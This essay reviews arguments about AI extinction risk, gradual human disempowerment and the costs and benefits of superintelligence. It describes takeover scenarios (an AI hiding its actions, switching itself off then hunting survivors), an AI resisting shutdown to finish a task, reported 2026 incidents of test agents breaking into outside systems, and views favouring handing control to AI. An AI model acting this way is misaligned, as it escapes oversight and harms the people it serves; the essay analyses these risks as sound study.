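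RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, studied the risk in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His three-person team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. The team examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

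The team judged nuclear war the least likely of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they thought some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Disease worried them more, because they thought engineered diseases could kill nearly everyone they reached. The AI would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves. Even a plague that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but deliberately heating the planet by much more powerful means might leave none.

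The team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but that nobody could rule it out. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to continue after society collapsed

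Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reach a similar view by tracing how a failure could spread. They distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment. Extinction would require something harmful to begin, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it and become a catastrophe for all of civilisation. Survival and recovery would then have to fail too. Evidence for one stage doesn't establish the next. For example, evidence that an AI can disable a power grid doesn't show that it can kill people who never had electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for the whole sequence, which is reasonable given how little anyone knows about the later stages.

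They also show that the sequence can begin without misalignment. A malicious person could use an AI that does exactly as its user asks, or competition could lead companies to release unsafe systems. So even if step 2 of the misalignment argument is wrong, some risk of extinction from AI would remain.

In any of these cases, the danger depends on how AI's abilities compare with people's ability to control them. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap at time *t* as *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), where the first term is what AI systems can do and the second is people's capacity to understand, restrict and interrupt them. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so the formula cannot be used to determine when the gap becomes dangerous. Safeguards could be adequate or inadequate whether the gap is widening or constant.

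RAND's first requirement seems to conflict with the misalignment argument, since Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, while in step 5 people could die as a side effect. An AI could meet the requirement without malice if it decided to kill everyone as a means to some other goal. RAND examined three threats that people already recognise, so its conclusion does not cover a superintelligence that ran most of the world's industry and gradually made the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. That would take much longer than a war or a plague, and it could happen only after people had lost the power to prevent it.

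Being widely scattered protects people much better from a sudden attack than from an opponent with centuries to spare. A comment on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, points out that an AI would have no need to hurry once people had permanently lost control. But an AI that secure would also have less reason to attack, because scattered survivors could not threaten it. Their survival would then depend on whether its other activities left them anywhere to live.

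### Stock's switch-off scenario

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock describes how an AI might wipe out humanity after serving it well for a hundred years. The AI helps to end poverty, runs transport and commerce, and becomes people's teacher, companion and lover, while robots learn to do all the work that people do now. Then it switches itself off without warning. Power, water, heating and communications fail everywhere at once, and people no longer know how to farm or live without machines. Stock supposes that 95 per cent of them die within months. The survivors don't attack the machines, because they don't suspect that anyone is to blame. Eventually the AI restarts, finds its equipment nearly intact and hunts down whoever is left.

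The scenario gives the AI everything on RAND's list, including robots that can carry on without people. With today's population, a 95 per cent death rate would leave about 400 million people alive, so the switch-off causes a collapse that becomes extinction only because of the hunt. The restart is a weak point, because something has to keep running to switch the AI back on, and power stations and computers deteriorate when nobody maintains them.

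Stock does not expect any of this to happen. He thinks an AI would have little use for Earth, since machines do badly in wet conditions and the cold vacuum of space would suit them better, with practically unlimited energy and room. People need only a thin layer at the surface of one planet, and very little energy by the standards of an advanced civilisation. He also thinks people are too useful as servants to kill, because they already work long hours and spend trillions of dollars building data centres, chip factories and power stations for AI.

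His first reason is more convincing about where AI might end up than about where it would begin, because the factories, mines and power stations it would need to reach space are on Earth. Cooling is also harder in space, where electronics can get rid of heat only by radiating it away. And even if people used very few resources, an AI might still have reason to remove them if it expected them to interfere. The fact that leaving people alone would take few resources gives an AI a reason to spare them only if it gives some weight to their survival or they pose no threat to it.

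The second reason is better for now. Advanced chip factories cost billions of dollars and rely on a large human workforce, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. This makes an early extinction much less likely and gives people time to notice and correct a problem. But as Butler recognised in 1863, such dependence protects people only until machines can maintain and reproduce themselves. In Stock's own scenario, robots can do this within a century. In the meantime, an AI could also obtain human labour by paying people who did not know whom they were working for.

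### Would AI seek power, and could people correct it in time?

LeCun's best-known objection is to step 3. He has long argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that machines will lack them unless somebody builds them in. This is a good answer to stories about robots that resent their masters, but step 3 doesn't depend on an instinct. A robot delivering medicine will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so avoiding shutdown helps it complete the delivery even if it has no fear of death. Developers might be able to train it to accept shutdown anyway. Whether they can do so reliably in systems much more capable than today's is part of the alignment problem, so LeCun's objection to step 3 depends on step 2.

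In mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. The incidents show that an agent can overstep its limits without any evolved drive to dominate, and that its developers may fail to contain it. They don't show that the agents had a lasting aim of gaining power, or that they could have defeated a determined effort to stop them. The incidents are therefore some evidence for steps 2 and 3, but much weaker evidence for steps 4 and 5.

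LeCun also expects people to have time to correct their mistakes. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), he thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually, through a series of increasingly intelligent systems. Developers will first build something about as intelligent as a cat and will add safeguards as they go. Many groups will be building AI at the same time, so people can use the good systems against any that go wrong.

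Carlsmith thinks this kind of correction is possible. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and people have refrained from cloning humans, though there might have been demand for it. But warnings don't always work. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse. Safer AI may also be slower or more expensive, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage to careless ones. The gradual progress LeCun describes makes the claim of irreversibility less convincing only if early failures are visible and people respond to them.

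The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that no correction would be enough, because safeguards would have to work forever. *Why They Disagree* reports that he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison goes too far, because lasting control, unlike perpetual motion, would not break any known law of physics. But small risks accumulate. A 1 per cent chance of losing control each year would become a chance of about 63 per cent over a century (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.634). To keep the total risk low, people would have to reduce the yearly risk as AI became more powerful.

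Good AI systems might help police dangerous ones, as LeCun suggests, and not all of them would need to be perfect. But they would need to be about as capable as the systems they were policing, and to fail in different ways. If every leading developer used similar training methods, the defenders and the attackers could share the same hidden flaw.

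## Could humanity lose control without dying out?

People could lose control even if no AI ever escaped or fought anyone, because companies, governments and individuals might hand over one decision after another to AI systems that follow their instructions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could permanently disempower humanity without a sudden takeover or jump in what AI can do.

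"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, and less visibly, all three depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and at least somewhat cooperative. If AI does the work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens, because a strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

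Governments have seized property and committed genocide even while they needed people. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs. Nobody has seen a society that could carry on without people, so the danger is easy to overlook and the argument is hard to test.

### Why a job might not pay enough to live on

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. So most people can buy things mainly because somebody needs their labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks, but AI might be able to do those too.

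Firms would have reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI system, while a person takes years to train, and the taxes and safety rules that apply to human workers mostly don't apply to AI. Expectations could speed up the change. If students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will have even more reason to use AI.

Even if AI is better at everything, total output is higher when people do the tasks at which they are least far behind. This principle, called comparative advantage, is often given as a reason people would still find work, but it doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on.

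Suppose an AI system costs $1 an hour and can design 20 machine parts or inspect 4 machines in that time. A person can design 1 part or inspect 2 machines in an hour. The AI's work costs $0.05 per design and $0.25 per inspection, and no employer will pay a person more than that. The person could therefore earn $0.05 an hour designing parts or $0.50 an hour inspecting machines. They choose inspection, where they have a comparative advantage, and earn ten times what they would from design. But if they need $2 an hour to live, that wage covers only a quarter of what they need.

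The result depends on how much AI is available. If computers were scarce and the price of the AI rose to $4 an hour, an inspection would cost $1 and the person would earn exactly $2. If firms could cheaply build more computers, the wage would fall again. The cost of living could rise or fall, because AI might make food and medicine cheaper while its owners bid up the price of land and energy. Some customers will pay extra for a human musician or nurse, but only if those customers have an income.

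Rising wages in the early years of automation may be weak evidence that people will always earn a living. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. This can happen because people are still essential for the remaining tasks, so their work becomes more valuable until too few of those tasks are left.

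### What ownership and taxes would change

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from AI displacing workers to people being unable to afford basic needs. Much of its proposed remedy is to make sure that people's needs are still met after they are displaced. The arithmetic is fairly encouraging. Over 2,000 working hours a year, the inspector needs $4,000 and earns $1,000. Shares worth $60,000 with a 5 per cent return would cover the missing $3,000. So would a 10 per cent tax on AI businesses, if those businesses produced $30,000 a year for each person. An automated economy could be rich enough to pay much more than this.

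But the money doesn't restore the inspector's bargaining power, because someone living on a government payment can't withdraw their labour as a worker can. Shares offer more protection because they come with legal rights, although many people own few or none. Shares can also become less important. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Similarly, if the economy doubled five times while the inspector's income stayed the same, the inspector's share of it would fall to one thirty-second of its original size.

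Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be prosperous but have less and less influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even their basic needs. Taxes and transfers could prevent absolute disempowerment even as people kept losing influence.

### States, culture and the missing safeguard

Redistribution would also make people depend on the state just as the state came to need them less. Governments have historically needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live largely on revenue from sources such as oil, have less reason to listen to their citizens. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect.

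Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, so a government that mistreats their families risks being overthrown. A state with automated forces would face much less risk, and AI surveillance might let it stop protests before they began. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

In culture, the safeguard is that ideas need people to carry them. A harmful ideology can spread widely, but it tends to disappear if it ruins the communities that believe in it. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create, spread and respond to culture among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people found that a few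 lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. But Sydney became famous because it fascinated people, so it is poor evidence that a culture could survive without them. The argument about culture is the most speculative of the three.

The economy, culture and the state can keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but they can also harm one another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes, and AI companies could do the same to protect their profits. Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains economic power over them. If it regulates AI-generated culture to protect the public from manipulation, it gains power over what people hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state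 would limit this, but leave the state more exposed to anything that manipulates voters.

Humanity could lose control without any AI planning it. A company that automates a department saves money, a country that automates its army gains an advantage, and a lonely person who talks to a chatbot feels better. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, limiting what AI may own or decide, and strengthening democracy, but they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

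### What does it mean to lose control?

In all of this, people lose power without any single AI necessarily gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, explain how this is possible by defining control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. Control has four requirements, and AI could undermine any of them:

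- **Setting and changing goals.** A company might buy an expensive AI system designed for one purpose and then find it too costly to change course.
- **Sensing, deciding and acting.** Officials might receive false information from an AI, or approve its recommendations without thinking.
- **Enough capacity to deal with whatever goes wrong.** In one experiment, people who had practised fractions with an AI assistant solved 57 per cent of the test problems after losing access to it, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had one.
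- **Parts that work towards the goals of the whole.** Social media algorithms that maximise attention can promote divisive material that few people would choose on reflection.

Enough AI-generated fake evidence could stop a court from reaching verdicts even if no AI had taken it over. Preventing AI from seizing power would therefore not be enough to keep people in control.

The definition of loss of control is very broad, and Chin and colleagues accept that people lose control in minor ways all the time, for instance when they miss a train. They also stress that whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. A delivery driver can lose control of a truck while the company still gets its parcels to customers. The important question is whether people can regain control, and in the extreme case, disempowerment, humanity never does.

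### Could people stop it?

People might lose control of AI systems even if they still owned the companies and elected the governments that used them. As long as courts enforce their legal rights, shareholders can dismiss an AI manager, but they have to know when to do so and be able to run the company without it. If a board could not follow the AI's reasoning and its competitors all used similar systems, its approval might become a formality.

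The comparison with oil states is less discouraging than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Norway was already an established democracy when it became rich from oil, and it has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a new source of government income. But Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals, its army and the oil industry itself, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need people for such work.

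Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people would do in response. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but ignore feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. People also respond to what they expect. Depositors who believe a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take over could cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, long before AI was able to take over.

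People have changed course before. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer, which began to recover after countries noticed the damage and banned the chemicals responsible. But replacing those chemicals was a small sacrifice compared with giving up the wealth and military power that AI might bring. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies and countries that resist to lose out to those that don't. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that humanity would lose power smoothly, but a violent conflict over AI could also end badly. Opposition would have the best chance early on, while governments still needed workers and soldiers.

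Aligned AI might defend people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that could represent them and keep up with faster machines. But an AI can be perfectly loyal to its user without helping anyone else. A company's AI could help the company replace its workers, while the workers' delegates argued against this with much less computing power. Delegates would be more useful if everyone had access to good ones and they helped people act together. An AI that could overrule companies and governments on everyone's behalf might end the harmful competition, but it would then be ruling the people it represented.

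### Rule by a benevolent AI

Some people who work in AI think that humanity losing control but surviving would be a good outcome, or at least the best one available. The essayist Ruxandra Teslo described their views in *Handing over humanity* (2026), when she had lived in San Francisco for three weeks. An employee of a large AI company told her that he saw no alternative to a superintelligence ruling humanity and hoped it would be benevolent. He would have preferred a different outcome, but his greatest fear was that everyone would die.

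Teslo reports that many people she met regard such a "handover" as one of the better possibilities. She also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were convinced it was fully aligned. Her report is good evidence that people in the industry hold this view, but a few weeks of conversations are too little to tell how common it is. Teslo herself doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and asks when most of humanity would get to consent.

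*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches a similar position for practical reasons. It argues that refusing to defer to AI will become uncompetitive as AI improves, and that controlling AI will eventually become infeasible. The paper considers letting AI do virtually all the work of building its successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. It says this would be safest with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, and would require systems that were not secretly working against people.

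Teslo considers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover. The group also produced the *AI 2027* scenario, but it presents this one as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. More time would allow more tests, but passing them would still not prove that the AI was aligned. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants the ruling AIs' values to change as they reflect, which would make it even harder for people to know what they were agreeing to.

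Chin and colleagues say people might give up control willingly. They mention Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI, and think a more successful ideology could persuade people to let AI set humanity's goals. They recommend changing those goals slowly enough to check that the new ones benefit people, and suggest that the slowness of international institutions may help.

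By that definition, people who hand over this power lose control even if they get everything they want. If an AI kept them fed and healthy whatever they did, they would have no more control over their food supply than over the sunrise. Consent makes the loss more legitimate, but people cannot consent for their great-grandchildren.

Losing control would be much less serious if people could reverse it. A patient who lets a surgeon make decisions during an operation can refuse the next one. Humanity could formally keep a similar right but lose the ability to use it. A reader's comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that keeping human institutions would be necessary for taking power back but probably not sufficient, because the larger risk is that they would atrophy. After a century without governing, people might not know how to run power stations or courts without the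 AI. The fractions experiment shows a small, short-term version of the same problem.

### Have comfortable people without power survived?

People who lost control to AI could clearly still survive in the biological sense. They could have children, friendships and long, healthy lives. Most people in history have had very little say in where their societies were going, and nobody thinks that medieval peasants failed to survive or that their lives were worthless. But other humans held power then, and the peasants' descendants eventually gained a share of it. If humanity's disempowerment were permanent, nobody's descendants could gain such a share.

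Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss if people could no longer direct resources towards human purposes, even if living standards never fell. They compare people in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they neither understand nor influence. The comparison suits an indifferent economy better than a benevolent ruler, because farmers don't raise cattle for the animals' benefit. People under a benevolent ruler would be more like children with loving parents, except that they would never grow up and take charge.

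If people lived comfortably but had no power, someone who mainly wants human lives to continue and go well would say they had survived in the sense that matters, while someone who thinks humanity should also decide what to become would say they had survived only in part. But even a person who cares only about comfort has reason to want some power, because people without it would have no way to correct an AI that misunderstood what was good for them or whose values changed.

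### Could this path end in extinction?

Kulveit and colleagues think losing control could lead to extinction. As in Moravec's forecast, AI-run industries might price people out of land and energy. Companies might also stop producing food and medicine for customers who could no longer pay. *Gradual Disempowerment* also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control in a way that led to its extinction. He placed 40 percentage points of that risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

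That is one researcher's judgement, and the timetable looks very fast. People who cannot afford food can still grow it if they have land, water and a tolerable climate, so to cause extinction the AI economy would have to take or ruin almost every habitable place. A ruler that gave any weight to human survival could prevent that while giving up little. Extinction therefore seems considerably less likely than disempowerment on this path.

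However, gradual disempowerment would make other causes of extinction more dangerous. As in Stock's switch-off scenario, a society that could no longer run its own farms or hospitals might not survive a failure that people today could repair. For the same reason, it would be much less likely to stop a misaligned AI.

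## What is the case for people flourishing alongside AI?

People who expect to do well alongside AI make three main arguments. AI could make them far healthier and richer. It could protect them from other dangers, such as pandemics and war. Or it could turn out to be a fairly ordinary technology that spreads slowly and stays under human control. These arguments don't all fit together, because a technology that takes decades to spread can't also transform medicine within ten years.

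### Abundance

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the best-known argument for abundance. It assumes that developers have built AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each 10–100 times as fast as a person. It then describes the next 5–10 years.

He doubts that intelligence alone could change the world overnight. Cells grow at their own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. So he asks how much each field would gain from more intelligence, and expects biology to gain a great deal.

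Amodei argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of it. Some came late. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If a lack of insight caused such delays, millions of AI researchers might make these discoveries ten times as fast, fitting 50–100 years of progress into 5–10. He is very sceptical that they could fit a century into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

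With that much progress, he thinks people might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by at least 95 per cent, cure most mental illness and live to about 150.

Some of these figures go beyond the trends Amodei bases them on. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year. A century at that rate would cut them by 87 per cent (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> = 0.867), and a cut of 95 per cent would take almost 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but largely because fewer children died. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different problem. A treatment might take decades to show an effect, so he hopes researchers will find reliable early signs of ageing to measure.

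He is less confident about economic growth, which depends more on governments and institutions. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, and sub-Saharan Africa goes from about $2,000 a person to China's present level in 5–10 years. Ten years at that rate would multiply output by 6.2. If the population stayed the same, that would be about $12,400 a person, close to China's level, but five years would bring only about $5,000. The region's population is growing by roughly 2.5 per cent a year, which would keep the ten-year figure below $10,000.

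Amodei describes a world in which "everything goes right". He says this requires people to avoid the risks of AI itself, and companies and governments to work to spread its benefits. Even with that work, he expects only about half of the health gains to reach the poorest countries within 5–10 years. He also thinks democracies must keep the upper hand, because he sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy as it does health. AI also makes propaganda and surveillance easier. His essay is therefore a better argument that abundance is possible than that it is likely. He runs a company that sells AI, and he admits that such companies can sound like propagandists when they describe its benefits.

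### Would there be anything left to do?

Amodei finds it harder to say how people would earn a living than how they would find meaning. He expects comparative advantage to keep people in work for a while, but thinks AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that the current economic system no longer makes sense. He suggests a universal basic income as part of a solution and says nobody has yet worked out the rest. On meaning, he points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. They enjoy swimming, games and friendship even when these produce nothing of economic value.

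Bostrom takes the question further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a "solved world" where people have almost every technology that physics allows and govern themselves well. Losing paid work would be the smaller problem, since people could fill their time with leisure. The larger one is that much leisure also has a practical purpose, which would disappear too. People would have little reason to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a device could put knowledge straight into their brains. A robot might even be better than parents at bringing up their child.

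Bostrom thinks life could still be good. People could feel intense pleasure, contemplate beautiful or profound things, and do activities for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions. For example, a woman who has promised to visit her grandfather has to go herself, because sending a machine wouldn't keep the promise.

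Artificial purposes are more convincing than they may sound. A cyclist who could drive up a mountain already accepts a pointless rule for the sake of a hard climb. Such purposes work less well when the result matters to somebody else. Parents want their children to thrive, so they could not treat child-rearing as a game if doing it themselves made the child worse off, though a child might reasonably prefer a clumsy parent to an expert robot. *Deep Utopia* is therefore a fairly good answer to people who think the best outcome would be empty, but it gives no reason to expect that outcome, because Bostrom assumes it so that he can examine it.

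### Protection

The protection argument is that AI could protect humanity from dangers it would face without AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that an aligned superintelligence could counter new biological weapons, help countries avoid war and predict the consequences of major decisions. It might also make vaccines available sooner. Regulators approved the Covid mRNA vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

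Suppose, purely for illustration, that building superintelligence carries a one-off 10 per cent risk of human extinction. If humanity survives, AI cuts the risk of extinction from everything else from 2 per cent a century to 0.2 per cent. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup> without AI and 0.90 × 0.998<sup>*n*</sup> with it. The two are equal when

*n* = ln 0.90 ÷ ln(0.98 ÷ 0.998) ≈ 5.8.

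So AI lowers the chance that humanity is still alive at any date in the next 580 years or so, and raises it at later dates. The last column of the table adds another option, in which people spend 50 years on safety research and halve the risk from AI before building it.

| Centuries from now | Chance of survival: never build | Build now, 10% risk | Build after 50 years, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
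| 1 | 98.0% | 89.8% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 88.6% | 88.9% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 88.2% | 92.3% |
| 50 | 36.4% | 81.4% | 85.2% |

The break-even point depends heavily on the risk from other dangers. If that risk fell from 10 per cent a century to 1 per cent, AI would break even after about 110 years. If it fell from 0.2 per cent to 0.02 per cent, breaking even would take more than 5,800 years. Natural disasters can't account for much of a 2 per cent risk per century, because humans have existed for around 3,000 centuries and would almost certainly not have lasted that long at that rate. Nearly all of it would have to come from dangers people have created, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

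AI could make those dangers worse. Bostrom warns that systems just short of superintelligence might help more people make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a war. If AI left the other risks at 2 per cent a century, the 10 per cent gamble would never be worth taking. The argument also depends on the risk from AI ending once people have built it, because a continuing risk of even 2 per cent a century would cancel the benefit.

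Waiting is much better than building AI now in this example, because fifty more years without AI's protection lower humanity's chance of survival by about 0.9 percentage points, while the research done in that time raises it by 5. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, analyses the same trade-off between the one-off risk from AI and the accumulating risk from everything else. Waiting makes sense as long as another year of research removes more risk than another year without AI's protection adds. If research kept halving the AI risk every 50 years, the best choice in this example would be to wait about 150 years, until that risk had fallen to 1.3 per cent.

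Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. A selfish person who wants to survive should accept an even higher risk, so safer techniques could tempt such people to build AI sooner. This is a serious problem for a plan to wait 150 years, because everyone who agreed to it would be dead before the benefits arrived.

### How much risk would be worth taking?

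In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk a society should accept in return for growth. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent historically in the United States, but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. He says he made up the risk figure to show how the trade-off works.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If using AI for another year carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, the expected loss is 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's. The gain is 10 per cent, so the risk is worth taking. But as people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more. The risk stops being worth taking when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because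 the expected loss then equals the gain.

Jones found that the result depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under log utility, a common assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction (1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup> = 0.33). If the value of extra money falls somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk. In that case well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth would not justify a large gamble. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should never start, because the first year's risk amounts to a 12 per cent loss, more than the 10 per cent gain.

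Jones makes an exception for longer lives. Another television adds little to a rich person's life, but extra years remain valuable. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) calculated that even quite cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 per cent of being killed by AI if it halved death rates. Somebody who cares only about staying alive would consider dying of cancer and being killed by AI equally bad.

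Bostrom builds his whole calculation on that comparison. He rejects the image of superintelligence as Russian roulette and compares it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

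(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. Most of that startling figure comes from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom also asks how long people should wait for better safety. If the AI risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls at a rate *r*, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

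where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, people should not wait at all. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
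| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small.

Bostrom's formula and the protection argument give very different answers for the same AI. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every 50 years, humanity has the best chance of surviving if it waits about 150 years, but under Bostrom's formula people should not wait at all. The formula gives the same result for any initial risk below about 62 per cent. The answers differ because an individual with 40 years left has a yearly risk of death of 2.5 per cent, more than a hundred times humanity's yearly risk of extinction in the example. People therefore have to decide whether they want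 to extend the lives of those already here or keep the species going.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that even people alive today want more than long, pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that he would not endorse this way of counting all things considered, and that he is working out what one part of a more complicated ethical view implies. That is legitimate, but it means nobody should quote the 97 per cent as the risk humanity ought to accept. Other commenters point out that AI could trap people in lives worse than death, which would make the gamble less attractive even to someone who doesn't care about future generations.

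The results also depend on preferences that people rarely state. If there is a 50 per cent risk that research can't reduce, valuing each future year 3 per cent less than the one before changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Old, ill and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people, so no single date suits everyone.

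Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He argues that researchers could learn most about safety once they had the system to test. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström regards this as advocacy for acceleration. In *Full Speed Ahead*, he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances, partly because he hopes to reach 65. Bostrom does favour a pause, but at a moment when stopping would be especially difficult. He acknowledges that the leading developer may be only a few months ahead of its rivals, which would leave it little time to pause.

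Economists have also studied how to reduce the risk before taking it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing AI risk could be justified in most of the cases considered, even if future generations were given no weight. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension*, added pauses to Jones's earlier model. A correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error and showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases where the original results had missed it.

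### The most useful AI could do the most harm

Jones points out that the benefits and dangers of AI are likely to go together. An AI that could plan experiments, order materials and direct laboratory staff well enough to cure most diseases could probably use the same abilities to create one. Someone who expects enormous benefits because AI will be extremely capable can't assume its risks will be as small as a weak system's.

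This changes the protection calculation. Suppose there is an equal chance that AI will turn out weak, with a 1 per cent risk of extinction, or powerful, with a 19 per cent risk. The average is still 10 per cent. But if only powerful AI can protect humanity from other dangers, getting that protection means accepting a 19 per cent risk, and the break-even point moves from about six centuries to nearly twelve.

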